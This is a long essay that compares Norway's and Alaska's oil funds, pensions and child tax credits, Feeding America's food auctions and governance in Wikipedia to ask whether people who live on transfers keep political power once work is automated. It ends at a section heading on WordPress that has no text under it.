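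Norway's parliament created the country's oil fund in 1990. The state puts all of its net income from oil and gas into the fund, whereas Alaska's constitution requires the state to save only a quarter of its royalties. Norway's oil income comes from a 78 per cent tax on oil companies' profits, the state's own shares in oil fields, and dividends from the majority state-owned oil company Equinor. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the whole fund abroad, partly to keep oil money from driving up wages and prices at home. At the start of 2026 the fund held a little over 20 trillion kroner, or about 2 trillion dollars, roughly three times as much per resident as Alaska's fund.

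Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule that, over time, they may spend only what they expect the fund to earn after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 per cent of the fund a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. On a fund of 20 trillion kroner, that allows 600 billion a year. A government can go above 3 per cent in a recession, as it did in 2020, and should stay below it in a boom. The money covers roughly a quarter of the national budget, and the government spends it together with tax revenue on services such as hospitals, schools and pensions.

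Parliament endorsed this rule as a guideline, not a law, so no court could enforce it, and a simple majority could vote to spend the entire fund. Norway's main parties have nevertheless followed the rule for a quarter of a century, while Alaska's politicians have ignored a dividend formula that is still law. Agreement between parties seems to matter more here than legal form. But Norway also had an easier task, because it kept its income tax and charges a 25 per cent sales tax on most goods, whereas Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has relied on its fund ever since.

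Parliament also has a say in what the fund may own. Under ethical guidelines dating from 2004, the fund does not invest in companies that make tobacco, nuclear weapons or cluster bombs, or that rely heavily on coal. An independent Council on Ethics can recommend dropping companies that contribute to serious human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or gross corruption, and Norges Bank makes the final decision. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while a commission reviewed the guidelines, although the fund's managers had not broken any rule. Parliament decided that applying the guidelines could cost too much, after the government warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet.

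### What voters control and what they still have to earn

Alaskans know exactly how large a dividend the legislature approved, but Norwegians can't tell how much of a hospital visit the oil fund paid for. This visibility has kept the dividend at the centre of Alaskan politics but hasn't protected it from cuts, because the same voters also want schools and no income tax. Cash lets a family buy whatever it is short of, such as heating fuel in a remote village. Public services give more to people who need more, such as cancer patients, whose treatment costs far more than a $1,200 dividend.

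Neither fund gives individuals an ownership stake. An Alaskan cannot sell her share of the Permanent Fund or keep it if she moves to another state, and since 2017 she can't sue for the full dividend set by the formula. Norwegians have no individual claim. People in both places control the money only by voting, and those who lose the vote have to accept the result. Elected officials have reduced Alaska's dividend, but the state has still paid one every year since 1982.

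Alaska also helps test Goldstein and Salib's claim that voters can keep a government responsive even if it does not need their work. Alaskans pay their state no income or sales tax, yet governors and legislators still bargain in public over what to give them, which mildly supports the claim. But Alaska's voters have protections that citizens of an independent country would lack. Federal courts can overrule the state, as they did with the first dividend plan, and anyone who dislikes its government can move to another state and work there.

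Both places are rich, but they only partly meet the condition of material plenty, because most people pay for ordinary goods out of wages. Alaska's $4,800 for a family of four is about an eighth of the state's official poverty line of a little over $40,000. If the state closed every school and gave the whole $4.0 billion transfer to its roughly 740,000 residents, each would get about $5,400 a year. The 600 billion kroner from Norway's fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, would come to about 107,000 kroner (some $11,000) each, too little to replace wages in one of the world's most expensive countries.

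Neither place meets the second condition, because a general strike would stop most of the economy and, in Norway, cut off most of the government's tax revenue. Neither meets the third, because both governments need police and soldiers who will obey them, and Norway drafts young men and women into its army. Norway meets the fourth condition, with 5.6 million people. Alaska does not, with fewer than a million, but that is still far too many to settle the dividend face to face, as the !Kung settled who got the meat.

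## Pensioners and children: two groups supported without working

Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, but millions of people live on a state pension. Retired people are the largest group who get most of their income from the state and do no work in return, and in democracies they can vote. Children are another large group whose work the economy does not need, but they can't vote. Comparing how governments treat the two groups can help test whether votes protect people who have no work to withhold.

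Social Security, the American federal pension programme, supported 70 million people in December 2025, about a fifth of the population. 401(k) Specialist's *2026 Social Security Trustees Report Moves Insolvency to 2032* (2026) breaks this down into 56 million retired workers and their dependents, 8 million disabled workers and their dependents, and 6 million survivors of deceased workers. The programme cost $1,609 billion in 2025, or about $23,000 per recipient, and will take 5.3 per cent of GDP in 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026). In Japan, which has an older population, about 36 million people, or 29 per cent, are 65 or over, and public pensions take between 9 and 10 per cent of GDP.

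Most of the American money comes from taxes on current workers. About 185 million of them paid in during 2025, or 2.6 for each recipient. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) expects this ratio to fall to 2.3 by 2034 and 1.9 by 2075.

### How Social Security made older people more active in politics

The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped turn older Americans from the least politically active age group into the most. The pension let people retire with enough money and free time to take part in politics, and it gave them a benefit to defend. Their activity protected the programme, which in turn kept them active. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans* adds that class and race affect participation less among older people than among younger ones.

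Richer people usually take more part in politics than poorer people, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer older people were more likely than richer ones to complain to officials about their pensions. They had more to lose, since the poorest two-fifths of older Americans got over 80 per cent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth got 18 per cent. The evidence on complaints comes from a 1990 survey with 235 older respondents. Only about one in twenty had complained, so the result probably depends on a dozen or so people.

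Campbell's other evidence is stronger. In a 1981 survey, 81 per cent of older people said they followed news about Social Security closely, compared with 54 per cent of younger adults. In the 1996 election, parties contacted poor older people as often as rich ones, but among younger people they contacted the rich more often. Retirement also gives people time. Older respondents reported over 12 free hours a day, while people aged 35 to 49 reported five.

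Campbell also found, in *Participatory Reactions to Policy Threats* (2003), that older people wrote to Congress more when politicians threatened these benefits. In May 1981, for example, President Reagan proposed a steep cut in pensions for people who retired early. Within about a week, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against it. In 1988 Congress expanded older people's health insurance and charged better-off pensioners extra for it. They protested, and Congress repealed the law the next year.

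People who depend on a programme do not always vote for the party that created it. In the 1930s, Franklin Roosevelt's government introduced Old Age Assistance, a payment to poor older people. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that the programme brought more elderly Republicans to the polls, so Roosevelt lost votes in Republican-leaning counties.

### Governments cut future pensions before current ones

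Older Americans have not blocked every cut. When Social Security was close to running out of money in 1983, Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months and began taxing the benefits of better-off pensioners. But the largest change, raising the full pension age from 65 to 67, affected nobody over about 45. Congress mostly spared existing pensioners and passed the cost to people still working.

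France followed a similar pattern. Its 2023 reform gradually raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64 and the contributions required for a full pension from 42 years to 43. The government used a constitutional power to pass it without a final vote in parliament, as Lockton's *France to reform its pension system* explains. Unions organised months of strikes, and more than a million people marched on the largest days, but the law took effect that September.

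President Macron's allies had already lost their majority in 2022, and they lost many more seats in the early election he called in 2024. In October 2025 his prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, offered to suspend the reform until January 2028, which DW reported would cost €400 million in 2026 and €1.8 billion in 2027. The National Assembly backed the suspension by 255 votes to 146, with support from the Socialists, the Greens and the far right, according to Spotmedia's *The French Parliament has voted to suspend the pension reform*.

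The gain for each worker was small. According to *Suspension of pension reform* (2026), from the government's information site Service-Public, a person born in 1964 can retire at 62 years and nine months instead of 63, and a person born in 1968 at 63 years and nine months instead of 64. RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) reports that the head of the national pension fund still expected nearly 70,000 extra people to retire in 2026.

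This dispute was mainly about workers' future pensions. Workers could strike, but their strikes did not stop the law. The 2024 election did more to change the government's position, though the strikes may have helped turn voters against the government.

The Senate's votes in November 2026 show more clearly how French politicians treat people who have already retired. Its right and centre majority planned to bring back the 2023 reform (Public Sénat, *Budget de la Sécu*, 2026) and voted to do so (Yehaiten, *Retraite à 64 ans*, 2026). In the same debates, the senators unanimously rejected a plan to save €5.5 billion by not fully indexing pensions above €1,260 a month to inflation (24matins, *Retraites*, 2026). They also kept a 10 per cent tax allowance for pensioners, but capped it at €1,000 (Jacquot, *Budget 2027*, 2026).

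The Assembly can overrule these Senate decisions. Local councillors, not the public, choose most French senators, so fear of losing pensioners' votes cannot fully explain why senators were so protective of them. Senators may also think it unfair to cut the income of people who can no longer go back to work.

### The child tax credit of 2021

In the United States, families with children can subtract a child tax credit from the income tax they owe. Before 2021 it was worth up to $2,000 per child, but parents who earned little got only part of it, and parents with no earnings got nothing. In March 2021, during the pandemic, Congress raised it for one year to $3,600 per child under six and $3,000 per child aged six to 17. It also made the credit fully refundable, so parents received all of it in cash even if they owed no tax. A family with children aged three and seven could get $6,600 instead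 of $4,000, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026). The tax agency paid half the credit in monthly instalments from July to December.

President Biden asked Congress to extend the larger credit, but Congress let it expire at the end of 2021, as Hughes recounts in *Lapse of Expanded Child Tax Credit Led to Unprecedented Rise*. Democrats needed all of their senators' votes, and one senator, Joe Manchin, wanted to limit the payments to parents who worked.

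Researchers usually track the effect with the supplemental poverty measure, which counts tax credits and food aid as income and subtracts taxes, medical bills and work expenses. The older official measure counts only cash income before tax, so it excludes the credit.

| Year | Children in poverty, supplemental measure |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.7% |
| 2021 | 5.2% |
| 2022 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 13.7% |
| 2024 | 13.4% |
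| 2025 | 13.4% |

The figures for 2020 to 2024 are the ones the government first published. It later found errors in the poverty thresholds, but correcting them changed the overall poverty rate by at most 0.3 percentage points and did not alter the trend, according to *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026).

Child poverty rose by 7.2 points in 2022, the largest increase on record, but other aid ended at about the same time as the larger credit. *What would 2022 child poverty rates have looked like* (Koutavas, Yera and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the rate would have been 8.1 per cent if the credit had continued, so losing it accounts for about 60 per cent of the rise. Parrott's *Record Rise in Poverty Highlights Importance of Child Tax Credit* gives 8.4 per cent, or about 56 per cent of the rise. Parrott runs a research group that campaigned for the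 credit, but the two estimates are close. Much of the remaining three points or so came from the end of stimulus payments, which had given families $1,400 per person in 2021. TIME also attributes some of the wider rise in poverty to inflation.

The expanded credit made less difference in 2021 than it would have once other pandemic aid had ended. The Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022) calculates that the expansion kept 2.1 million children out of poverty that year, compared with about 3 million in Parrott's estimate for 2022. The National Academies estimated that other pandemic programmes had already cut child poverty in 2021 from 17 per cent to 5.7 per cent. That left fewer poor children for the credit to help, and they found that it lowered the rate by only 1.7 points.

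A permanent credit might also lead some parents to work less. The National Academies modelled this using 2018 data and found that the reduction in work would make the fall in poverty smaller under most of the designs they tested, but would not cancel it. A permanent credit much like the 2021 one would have lowered child poverty from 11.1 to 6.5 per cent before allowing for any change in work.

Congress has since raised the ordinary child tax credit to $2,200, but about 19 million children still get only part of it or none because their parents earn too little, according to First Focus on Children's *The Kid Angle*. About a dozen states introduced their own refundable credits, which held down child poverty there, according to Accounting Today's *State child tax credits held down kids poverty rates, study shows*.

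### Did votes make the difference?

Congress let millions of children fall back into poverty within a year, while no recent American government has cut current pensions on anything like that scale. This fits the idea that votes protect people whose work is not needed, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

Children have parents who vote. Tens of millions of voters lost money when the expanded child tax credit expired, but that was not enough to save it. They had received monthly payments for only half a year, while people plan their retirement around Social Security for decades.

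The larger credit also needed a vote in Congress to continue, whereas pensions continue without one. The retirement fund is due to run out in 2032. Pensions would then be cut automatically by 22 per cent, according to CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). A speaker at a June event held by Brookings (2026), a research institute in Washington, expected Congress to prevent the cut. If it does, that will be better evidence of pensioners' power than the comparison with children, because Congress will have had to act to protect them.

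Whether poverty is more common among older Americans or children depends on the measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) gives an official poverty rate of 9.8 per cent for people aged 65 and over and 13.4 per cent for children. On the supplemental measure, older people have the higher rate, at 15.4 per cent against 13.4 per cent, mainly because of their medical bills. Their official rate fell from 28.5 per cent in 1966 to 14.6 per cent in 1974, mostly because Congress raised Social Security benefits, while the rate for children fell only from 17.6 to 15.4 per cent.

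The strongest evidence against the idea is that some adults who could vote lost their support anyway. In 1996 Congress replaced the federal guarantee of cash help for poor families with a programme that had work requirements and a five-year limit. Most of the adults affected were mothers, who had the same right to vote as pensioners. But there were far fewer of them, they voted less, and many other voters thought they should be working. Campbell's research suggests that welfare discourages its recipients from taking part in politics, while Social Security encourages it. A vote therefore seems to protect people best when they belong to a large, organised group that others think deserves the money.

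### If most adults lived on transfers

Pensioners have protections besides their votes, and full automation would remove several of them. One is the belief that they have paid for their pensions. Campbell quotes Roosevelt, who wanted workers' contributions to give them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits. People who lost their jobs to machines after thirty years of work could make the same claim, but their grandchildren could not if they had never had a job.

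Pensioners also have working relatives. If the state stopped paying pensions, many workers would have to support their parents, so they have a selfish reason to defend payments they do not yet receive. In a fully automated economy, most of those relatives would live on transfers too.

Workers also expect to retire one day. This is probably the main reason they accept paying for other people's pensions, and why French workers went on strike over a benefit that was years away. They could put pressure on any government that broke its pension promise by refusing to pay or stopping work. If a few owners of machines paid for everyone instead, those owners would not expect to need the payments themselves. Kuwait's government needs no taxpayers at all, and most of its citizens have no group of taxpayers to defend their benefits.

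Paying all 270 million or so American adults the $23,000 a year that the average Social Security recipient now costs would take about $6.2 trillion a year, or roughly a fifth of current GDP. An economy that produced at least as much as today's without human work could afford that. Making the owners keep paying would be harder, though Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think that such transfers could last.

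People living on transfers would still be able to vote after automation, and they would be a majority of the population rather than a fifth. It would be harder to look down on them for not working, and they would have plenty of time for politics, as pensioners do now. But an election helps them only if the losers accept the result. Today's pensioners do not have to enforce it alone, because workers, taxpayers and soldiers also have reasons to defend elections.

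The United States, France and Japan easily meet the condition of having millions of people. They have only partly achieved material plenty, since many pensioners and children are still poor. Production does not depend on either group's work, but it would stop without working-age adults. All three governments still need soldiers and police who will obey them.

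## How American food banks share out free food

American food banks receive goods instead of money to spend as they choose, so somebody has to decide which goods go where. When a food company has a truckload it cannot sell, it often gives it to Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States. Feeding America passes it on to one of more than 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. The food bank pays nothing for the food and only has to fetch it. But a truckload of pasta that goes to Ohio can't also go to Texas, so Feeding America still needs a rule for deciding who gets the food.

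### The queue before 2005

Until 2005, Feeding America's head office used a queue to share out food among food banks. In *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2017) describes how the queue worked and how he helped to replace it. Head office gave each food bank a need score, the "Goal Factor", based roughly on the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. The food bank that had received the least food relative to its score came first. Head office called to offer it a load, and it had four to six hours to accept or refuse.

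If a food bank refused a load, head office offered it to the next one, but still counted it against the food bank that had refused. This rule was meant to please donors, who wanted their warehouses cleared. According to Altmann's *Choice by Design*, only about ten food banks could consider a load before it went back to the donor.

The queue provided equal pounds of food per client, as head office wanted. A food bank with a 1 per cent higher score got 1.01 per cent more food. But the rule treated a pound of crisps like a pound of peanut butter, and head office did not know what food banks already had. About three-quarters of their food came from other sources, mostly local donors. The Idaho food bank got offers of potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. In *Food Banks' Pickle*, the radio reporter Jacob Goldstein (2015) interviewed Susannah Morgan, who ran a food bank in Alaska.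 She needed fresh produce, but head office offered her a truckload of pickles in five-gallon buckets.

Feeding America's head office could not decide where to send each load by asking which food banks wanted it. Chicago Booth's *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, an essay by Prendergast, points out that they would all have said yes. A request is informative only if making it reduces a food bank's chance of getting something else. Prices have that effect, but Feeding America did not want to charge real money, because food banks in rich areas might raise more and outbid those with the largest number of hungry people.

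### A currency that buys only food

Eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four University of Chicago academics spent more than a year working on a replacement. One director, John Arnold, told Prendergast at the start that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, but he later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

The Choice System, which began in July 2005, uses a currency called shares. Feeding America issues shares to food banks in proportion to their need scores, and food banks can spend them only on loads of food in its auctions. Food banks submit sealed bids twice each weekday, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight Feeding America redistributes all the shares spent that day, again in proportion to need. If the food supply grows by 5 per cent in a year, Feeding America issues 5 per cent more shares. This keeps prices fairly steady,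 so food banks can use past prices to decide what to bid.

Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares. A food bank that wins a load of fizzy drinks with a bid of minus 500 receives 500 shares for taking it. Under the queue, staff had to press food banks to accept such loads. The designers did not allow negative bids for fresh produce. It was so plentiful that such bids might have pushed the average price of all food below zero on some days, and the midnight redistribution would then have taken shares from every food bank.

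Many of the other rules protect small food banks:

- Sealed bids, with every load listed at least two hours ahead, prevent a large food bank from paying someone to watch the screen and outbid rivals in the last seconds.
- Two or more food banks can bid together and split a truckload.
- Food banks with below-median need scores can borrow shares without interest and repay them from at least half of their nightly allocation. Between 2008 and 2011, about 11 per cent of winning bids used this credit.
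- A committee of three directors can grant extra shares after a hurricane or a factory closure. Prendergast reported in 2017 that nobody had ever appealed to it, though Altmann found a food bank that spent more than its score should have allowed and suspects it had done so.

Food banks can also sell their own surplus for shares. According to Prendergast's draft *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016), Feeding America taxes these sales at 10 per cent, because a food bank with food to sell probably has enough. Many food banks still give their surplus to each other. Morgan told Goldstein that food banks rely on each other for fundraising ideas and help advertising jobs, and that gifts of food keep those relationships going.

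### One bid, from the screen to the midnight payout

In November 2025 Daryle Bascom, who runs operations at a food bank in Columbia, Missouri, wanted baby formula because a government shutdown had disrupted the programmes that usually supply it. In Feeding America's auction, he bid on a truckload of formula and another of popcorn, cookies and meat snacks. He won the snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a New York food bank for 40,000, more than he had in his account, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).

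Bascom's food bank then had to collect the snacks, and its 3,000 shares went into the midnight pool. Altmann's data for 2014 to 2017 allow a rough estimate of how long it takes to earn them back. Food banks won about 33 loads a day at an average bid of 2,134 shares, so they spent about 70,000 shares a day. The data cover 165 food banks with an average need score of 1, so each food bank's fraction of the pool is its need score divided by 165.

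| Need score | Shares received each night | Auction days to earn 3,000 | Auction days to earn 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (lower than 90% of food banks) | 68 | 44 | 589 |
| 0.62 (median) | 263 | 11 | 152 |
| 2.46 (higher than 90% of food banks) | 1,044 | 3 | 38 |

A median food bank would get back only about 11 of the 3,000 shares that night. It would have to save for about seven months to buy the formula, so its director has to think hard about what else the shares could buy. A food bank with a low score would have to save for more than two years, which is why the designers added credit and joint bids.

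The price also reflected an emergency that a fixed rule would not have accounted for. In Prendergast's figures for 2005 to 2011, baby food was one of the cheaper categories, priced below snacks. In the week of Bascom's bid, a load of baby formula cost 13 times as much as a load of snacks.

### What changed after 2005

Relative prices varied far more than in a supermarket. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of fresh produce sold for about 8 per cent of the price of the median type of food, while cereal, nappies and pasta sold for more than three times the median price. A food bank could get 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Produce was cheap because food banks already had so much of it from other donors that another truckload was worth little to them, not because poor families disliked vegetables.

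Food banks also began to choose very different things. Prendergast classed those that bought more than the average amount of expensive food as "food rich" and the others as "food poor". The food poor got 66 per cent more of the cheap foods and 10 per cent more of the expensive ones than they had under the queue. The food rich got less of both because they left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

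*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation made the food worth 21 per cent more to food banks, or $115 million a year. Shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Small food banks got 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones.

Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds a year, from a little over 200 million, though it is less clear that the auctions caused this. Donors had a new reason to give, because food banks now usually collected a load within 12 hours, whereas loads had sometimes sat for three days. But food banks' own sales added only about 12 million pounds a year, and Hurricane Katrina, which struck within two months of the launch, may have prompted some of the early giving.

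Prendergast had helped to design the system he was assessing, so Altmann's separate estimate is useful. Altmann simulated the old queue and found that the auctions benefited food banks as much as a 32.7 per cent increase in the food supply would have, and that 87.9 per cent of food banks were better off. Under the queue, food banks didn't know when the next offer would come, so they were about three times as likely to accept any given load and took food that others needed more. An earlier version of the study, Altmann's *Choice, Welfare, and Market Design*, put the gain at 17.1 per cent. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though all these estimates are positive.

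Discount stores now buy much of the surplus that companies used to donate, so the quality of donations has fallen. Some wealthier food banks have mostly stopped bidding.

### The old argument about planning

The queue's failure resembles one that economists debated for decades. Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) that a state that owned all the machines and materials could not plan rationally. Without a market, these things would have no prices, and planners could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel. Friedrich Hayek added in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is about a particular time and place, such as the fact that a warehouse in Idaho is full of potatoes.

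The Polish economist Oskar Lange had replied to Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37). He proposed that a planning board set prices for machines and materials by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. Managers of public firms would use those prices to keep costs down. Hayek objected that a board would adjust prices too slowly and only for broad categories of goods. By the 1960s Lange thought that a computer could simply solve the equations.

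The Choice System supports part of Lange's case and part of Hayek's. As Lange hoped, prices can work without private owners seeking a profit, and with budgets that an administrator sets. But bidders, rather than a board, set a new price for every truckload, which is close to what Hayek thought a board could not do.

Feeding America's share system does not answer Mises, whose main concern was production. Feeding America hands out food that companies have already made, and those companies used ordinary prices to decide what to make. Its staff can see from share prices that they should ask donors for more cereal, but not whether the country should build another cereal factory.

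### Whether AI could do without prices

Goldstein and Salib distinguish two functions of prices, which are eliciting information from people and aggregating it, or combining what many people know. They accept that computers have made it possible to aggregate information without markets, but they doubt that AI could take over eliciting it, because much of what people know about their own wants is tacit. People can't put this knowledge into words, but they act on it when they see a price. Goldstein and Salib also cite Hayek's later, stronger view that some of this information does not exist until somebody has to choose.

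The best argument for AI planning is that much of the information revealed by prices may be quite easy to measure. Altmann attributes 93 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in food banks' stocks. Food banks bid when their shelves are empty and stop when they are full. Scanners could report those stocks all day. An AI planner could learn how fast each food bank gets through pasta, question every director each morning, and assign all the day's loads and lorries together. It could send formula to the place with the most hungry babies rather than the one with the most shares.

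Altmann's simulations give this some support. About 48 per cent of the gain over the queue came from allocating a day's loads together instead of one at a time, and 16 per cent from letting every food bank consider every load. A planner might do both without prices. Only 36 per cent came from letting food banks show how badly they wanted a load.

But Altmann never saw the stocks and had to infer them from bids. The earlier version of the study attributed only 45 per cent of day-to-day variation to stocks. Altmann also could not simulate a system that allocated loads together without bids, so the 48 per cent may partly depend on bidding.

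An AI planner would also bring back food bank directors' incentive to exaggerate, since their deliveries would depend on what they told it. Scanners would stop a director from hiding a warehouse of potatoes, but not from overstating how much her clients need nappies. The planner could discourage this by giving her less next week whenever she asked for more this week. It would then be keeping a budget for her and deducting from it for each request, which is most of what a price does.

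Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfectly informed planner could not make anyone better off than a competitive market does without making someone else worse off. This follows from a standard theorem, but the theorem assumes there is no monopoly, pollution or other market failure. It also takes as given what people own at the start, which a government can change.

When production is cheap, the harm a planner's mistakes do matters as much as the quality of its information. Someone who is sent a chair she doesn't like can ask for another, because chairs cost almost nothing. But if the planner gives the only house on a beach to someone who hardly cares about the sea, nobody can make a second one. AI planning is therefore most plausible for goods that machines make cheaply. It is weakest for things that stay scarce, because people have the most reason to exaggerate how much they want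 them.

### If bargaining cost almost nothing

AI might instead make markets work better. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to search, negotiate and write contracts for people at very low cost. An agent could compare thousands of flats or ask fifty plumbers for quotes. Agents could also make it easy to find out what people want, verify their identities and enforce agreements. This could make it practical to use complicated methods of allocating goods that economists had designed only on paper.

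Shahidi and colleagues also see limits to AI agents. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to an agent. A buyer cares about schools, noise, light and dozens of other things, and may not be able to describe them all. Agents could also flood markets with offers and make prices harder to compare.

The "Coasean" in their title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who showed how much of economic life depends on the cost of making deals. He is best known for arguing that if bargaining were free and everyone's rights were clear, people would agree on an efficient outcome whoever held the rights at first. Suppose a data centre gains $1,000 a month by running noisy fans at night, and the noise does $1,500 of harm to a neighbour. If she has a right to quiet, the owner won't pay enough to change her mind, and the fans stop. If the owner has a right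 to make noise, she can pay him $1,200 a month to stop the fans, which leaves her with the same quiet but less money.

If she has less than $1,000 a month to offer, the fans keep running, however good her agent is. Bargaining starts from what each party already owns, and cheap agents would not change that. A perfect negotiator could not have won the formula for Bascom either, because the winning bid was larger than his balance. People who had lost their wages to machines and owned nothing else would have nothing to offer, even with excellent agents.

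### Who issues the shares and defines need

Feeding America set each bidder's starting budget of shares according to a need score. Nobody works for shares or inherits them, so prices do not depend on wages or inherited wealth. A rich society could do the same for things that stay scarce, such as weeks in a seaside house, by giving everyone an equal or need-based budget. Prendergast thinks such a currency works only when the same people keep bidding and new goods keep arriving, so that losing bidders have a reason to save. It would therefore suit holidays better than homes that people keep for life.

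Someone would still have to issue the currency and define need. Feeding America's score counts people below the poverty line and, with different weights, those a little above it. Its designers also wanted to adjust for local food donations, but for every statistic they considered, someone knew of a food bank where it would be wrong, so they settled for the tax on sales. The food banks then voted for the whole plan by a large margin. The 10 to 12 million people who visit pantries each year had no vote and hold no shares, so the bids reflect what directors think those people want.

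Food banks also have protections that citizens might lack. They get most of their food from other sources, including local donors, so Feeding America cannot leave a member without food by lowering its need score. If a government paid people's whole income in shares, whoever controlled the need score could cut someone off, as Kuwait's officials did, and that person would have no local donors to turn to. The system is also far from a fully automated economy, because companies, drivers and volunteers do the work that makes the food free. It has only about 200 bidders and needs no police to enforce its rules.

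## Who holds power in Wikipedia and free software

Some people in Wikipedia and free software projects have power over others, occasionally a great deal of it, even though information is now almost free of scarcity. Another copy of Wikipedia costs almost nothing, so nobody has to ration it as Feeding America rations truckloads of food. The same is true of WordPress, the free program behind more than 40 per cent of the world's websites. Volunteers write nearly all of Wikipedia and a good deal of free software, which is software that anyone may run, study, change and share. Anyone who dislikes how a project's leaders behave may copy the whole project and start a rival, which programmers call a fork.

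### What free copying leaves scarce

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm* that economists recognised only two ways to organise production, markets and managers. He identified a third, which he called peer production, in projects such as Linux, a free operating system. People chose their own tasks and shared the results, without a boss or prices. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), which summarises the theory, says that in the right conditions people need only "the flimsiest of incentives" to get to work.

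Several things stay limited in Wikipedia and free software, so somebody has to have the right to decide how they are used. A stranger can write a change to a program in an hour, but somebody trustworthy has to check it, because one bad change could break millions of computers. Servers cost money. Only one encyclopedia can call itself Wikipedia, because the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity, owns the name. An article has only one current version, so two editors who want different opening sentences cannot both have their way.

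### Michels's law and 683 wikis

The sociologist Robert Michels studied why small groups of officials came to run European socialist parties that believed in democracy. His "iron law of oligarchy", published in 1911, holds that as a voluntary organisation grows, a few early leaders take control of its administration. They then begin to care more about preserving the organisation and their places in it than about what the members want.

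*Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested this on wikis, websites that readers can edit. The study used complete records from 2004 to April 2010 for 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a company that hosted sites about subjects such as *World of Warcraft* and *Lost*. Its measures centred on administrators, the users who can delete pages, lock them and block other people. A wiki can have any number of administrators at no cost, as Shaw and Hill point out, so Hirsch would have called any shortage of them socially imposed.

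| Measure | Michels's prediction for a growing wiki | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator | Fall | 19% lower for each 2.7-fold rise in registered contributors |
| Administrators' edits to pages about rules and procedures, for a given total of such edits | Rise | 3% more for each 1% more accounts |
| Experienced contributors' edits that administrators undid, for a given total of their edits | Rise | 5% more for each 1% more accounts |

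The first result implies that a wiki's odds would be about 38 per cent lower if it grew tenfold. The third result matters most for Michels's law because when administrators undo a veteran's work, the two sides disagree and the administrators win. Administrators who do more paperwork may just be saving everyone else the trouble.

There are more innocent explanations. A wiki with enough administrators has little reason to appoint more, and as its articles improve, a well-meant edit is more likely to make one worse. The effect sizes are also hard to take literally, since if the third result held while a wiki doubled, the number of undone edits would rise about 32-fold. The direction of the findings is more believable, but the wikis were mostly fan sites hosted by one company over a decade ago. Some were clearly more democratic than others, and Shaw and Hill could not say why. *Deconstructing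 written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats it as an open question whether free software follows the same pattern.

### How Wikipedia settles disputes

When two Wikipedia editors disagree about whether an article should call a politician corrupt, they are supposed to argue it out on the article's discussion page. If that fails, they can invite comments from other editors. After a few weeks, somebody uninvolved reads the arguments and decides which side Wikipedia's policies support, even if that side has fewer votes. An administrator will usually briefly block an editor who undoes other people's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. Persistent offenders get longer blocks, then bans from a topic or from the whole site. An Arbitration Committee of up to 15 volunteers, elected by experienced editors in a secret ballot, handles the hardest cases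 and can dismiss administrators.

English Wikipedia had fewer than 900 administrators in 2025, about half as many as in 2011, and only around half of those were active. Well over 100,000 registered people edit it in a typical month. It appointed more than 400 administrators in 2007 but about twenty or fewer a year between 2018 and 2023. The number of editors had stopped growing by then, so growth cannot explain the decline, even though the result looks like Michels's law. Many editors blamed the selection process, saying that a week of public questioning put good candidates off. In October 2024 they tried a secret ballot instead, and elected 11 administrators at once. They also adopted a recall rule, under which an administrator has to win a new vote or step down if 25 experienced editors sign a petition within a month.

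The Wikimedia Foundation can overrule Wikipedia's volunteers because it owns the servers. In June 2019 it banned an administrator known as Fram from English Wikipedia for a year, based on complaints it would not publish, and allowed no appeal. About twenty administrators resigned in protest. The Foundation then let the Arbitration Committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban but did not make Fram an administrator again. The volunteers had leverage because Wikipedia needs people to remove vandalism every day.

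### How WordPress's co-founder cut off a competitor

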